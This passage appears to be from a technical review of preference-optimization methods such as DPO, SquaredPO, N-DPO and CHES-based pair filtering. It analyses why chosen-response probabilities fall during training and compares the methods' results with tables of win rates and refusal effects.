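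The same loss can also be derived from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset is at least as good as those in the pair. Under this restricted penalty, the optimal policy then gives each response in the pair at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the point at which $f$ is lowest. This bound holds when $c$ is at most 1. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues therefore call $f$ *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at 1 or above.

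They prove that the condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. When $c$ is exactly 1, the chosen response still can't rise above its reference probability at this optimum. The forced drop is also small. A factor of 0.37 lowers a log-probability by 1, while the log-probabilities of the chosen responses in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment fell by about 50.

The method they test, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1 and isn't convex. Its loss is

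$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\log t_w - \frac{\beta}{t_l}\log t_l\right).$$

SquaredPO is DPO with a β that grows as a response loses probability. The change in β probably matters more than the position of the minimum. Suppose β is set to 0.1 and the best response outside the dataset has a reward 1 higher than the chosen response. At the optimum under the restricted penalty, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 11 with the KL divergence, but by only 1.7 with SquaredPO.

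However, the growing β applies to the rejected response too. If β is 0.01, as in the experiments, and the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the value inside the logistic function reaches 1 once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 3.4, compared with 100 in DPO. After a fall of 5, the pair has almost no further effect on training. SquaredPO may therefore limit displacement mainly by ending training on each pair early. The response that has fallen further gets the larger weight, and that is normally the rejected one, so SquaredPO doesn't limit displacement by favoring the chosen response.

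The results fit this interpretation. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR summaries and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its summaries were hardly better than those of the untrained model. This is a poor test of how much SquaredPO can learn, because DPO's best result was also close to 50% and the researchers used settings that were standard for DPO.

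Chosen responses still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Among those whose probability fell in the first epoch, it kept falling in each of the next three for 99.6% with DPO and 4.2% with SquaredPO.

### A few tokens carry much of the fall

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and measured how each token's log-probability changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the largest fall within each response was typically around 10.

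One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of all the other tokens stay the same. The policy has become very unlikely to use that token at that point, but it may otherwise write much the same answer. This helps explain how answers can improve while the probability of the chosen responses falls sharply.

Im and colleagues attribute most of the displacement to such outliers, but the two distributions alone don't establish this. In a 200-token response, an average change of just −0.05 per token would also lower the total by 10.

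Their remedy is to hold the pair's combined probability steady. With $p(y)$ again for the exponential of the average log-probability per token, they add the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w) + p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

to length-normalized DPO, which gives N-DPO, and to SimPO, which gives N-SimPO. They justify it by the constant $Z(x)$ that DPO drops, arguing that the loss contains too little information to keep probabilities properly normalized. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, however, and the length-normalized values in the penalty aren't shares of that total. It makes more sense to see the penalty as a restraint on both responses drifting in the same direction.

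Suppose both responses start at an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, so that $p$ is 0.37 for each. If the rejected response falls to −1.1, the chosen one has to rise to about −0.91 for the penalty to be zero. If the rejected response falls to −3, the chosen one has to rise to −0.38, which is close to memorizing it. The penalty therefore also discourages pushing the rejected response down very far.

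When the total has fallen, the penalty raises the probability of both responses, unlike an SFT term. It acts most strongly on the least likely tokens, because the same increase in probability changes the log-probability more when the probability is small. Token probabilities changed in a similar overall pattern under N-DPO and DPO, but the largest falls were much smaller with N-DPO.

Im and colleagues compared the methods on three models. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change, in percentage points, across seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

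| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 5.2%, −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1%, −3.4 | 25.5%, +3.7 | 8.7%, −4.8 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |

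N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. The relative gain for Llama is about 15%, although the paper claims "over 20%". Some of N-DPO's advantage may come from length normalization, which plain DPO lacks, but Im and colleagues report that removing the penalty while keeping the normalization lowered performance. The penalty did not consistently help SimPO. It slightly lowered the win rate of two models, and it raised OLMo's win rate but lowered its performance on the other tests by about 4 points.

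The older remedies did badly. Training with DPO-Positive left two models' win rates about the same and lowered the third's. Adding an SFT term lowered the Llama model's win rate from 18.8% to 4.1%, a drop so large that the settings may have been poor. After this training, the model's length-normalized implicit reward ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, worse than guessing. However, Yuan and colleagues found in the HyPO paper that an SFT term slightly improved DPO's win rate.

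### Choosing the pairs

A developer can also leave the loss alone and remove the pairs that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tried this on the refusal task in which DPO had made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, where

$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \bar H_w \cdot \bar H_l - \|\bar H_w\|^2,$$

and $\bar H_w$ and $\bar H_l$ are the averages of the hidden embeddings over the two responses.

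The original score, which uses sums, would introduce a length bias. Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in half of 1,000 pairs and all the hidden embeddings are the same. The 50 pairs with the lowest original scores would then all have a longer chosen response. Keeping only those pairs would turn a balanced dataset into one in which length predicts the label perfectly.

Razin and colleagues compared four ways of training on the task.

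| Training | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term, all pairs | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | Larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on "gold" pairs | No drop |

The gold pairs are the ones described earlier, which a diverse set of other models wrote and human raters labeled.

Filtering worked well here, but it kept only 5% of the roughly 370 pairs, or about 18. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and beyond that refusals dropped again. Low-scoring pairs also tended to contrast a refusal with a non-refusal. A developer who already has responses labeled this way might do just as well by keeping only the pairs with one of each, without computing any scores. Filtering by CHES would be more useful for open-ended tasks, where such labels don't exist, but the experiment on refusals doesn't show that it works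 there.

### Whether a higher probability means better answers

The chosen response's probability is a poor guide to behavior. After filtering, the models refused more often even though their chosen responses had still become less likely. In Im and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on all three models than either DPO with an SFT term or DPO-Positive, although both methods are designed to stop that probability from falling.

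Outlier tokens make a response's log-probability an even less reliable measure. If a remedy raises one token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the response's log-probability rises by 6.9, but the policy still picks a different token at that point 99% of the time. Im and colleagues see an advantage in their penalty working mainly through unlikely tokens, since this disturbs the policy's ordinary output least. For the same reason, the recovery in probability can't itself explain much of any improvement in the answers.

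Stopping the fall in probability seems most useful when there are few acceptable answers or when training runs for too long. Meng and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to SimPO recovered some of the lost accuracy on GSM8K but greatly reduced the win rate. SquaredPO outperformed DPO only after the first epoch. In both cases, the remedy kept the policy from getting worse rather than teaching it the preference more effectively.

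### What imitation does to length and style

Most of these remedies add an SFT step, so they should also pull the policy towards the length and style of the chosen responses, which could reduce some biases. In Park and colleagues' experiment on HH-RLHF, DPO doubled the length of answers. Imitation would have pulled them back towards the chosen responses' average of about 80 tokens. Likewise, if 80% of the chosen responses contain bullet lists, imitation raises the policy's rate only to 80%, whereas DPO can push it well above that.

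But imitation also teaches habits that DPO alone would not. Suppose the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses both open 90% of their answers with "Certainly". The word doesn't predict which response was chosen, so DPO doesn't train the policy to use it more or less often. An SFT term would train the policy to use it 90% of the time. Imitation also makes the policy worse if it already writes better answers than the chosen ones, which may be part of what happened to the Llama model. On-policy pairs largely avoid this problem, because the policy would be imitating the better of its own answers.

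There is little direct evidence on how these remedies affect length. When answers get longer, raw win rates tend to rise more than length-controlled ones. With OLMo, N-DPO raised the raw win rate by 3.7 points over plain DPO and the length-controlled rate by 0.9, but with the Llama and Mistral models the two rates rose by about the same amount. CPO's very long answers may not be due to its SFT term, because CPO also lacks the reference model's correction for length. A better test would train the same model with and without each remedy, once on pairs whose chosen responses are longer than the model's usual answers and once on pairs where they are shorter. If imitating the chosen responses affects length, the remedy should lengthen answers in the first case and shorten them in the second.
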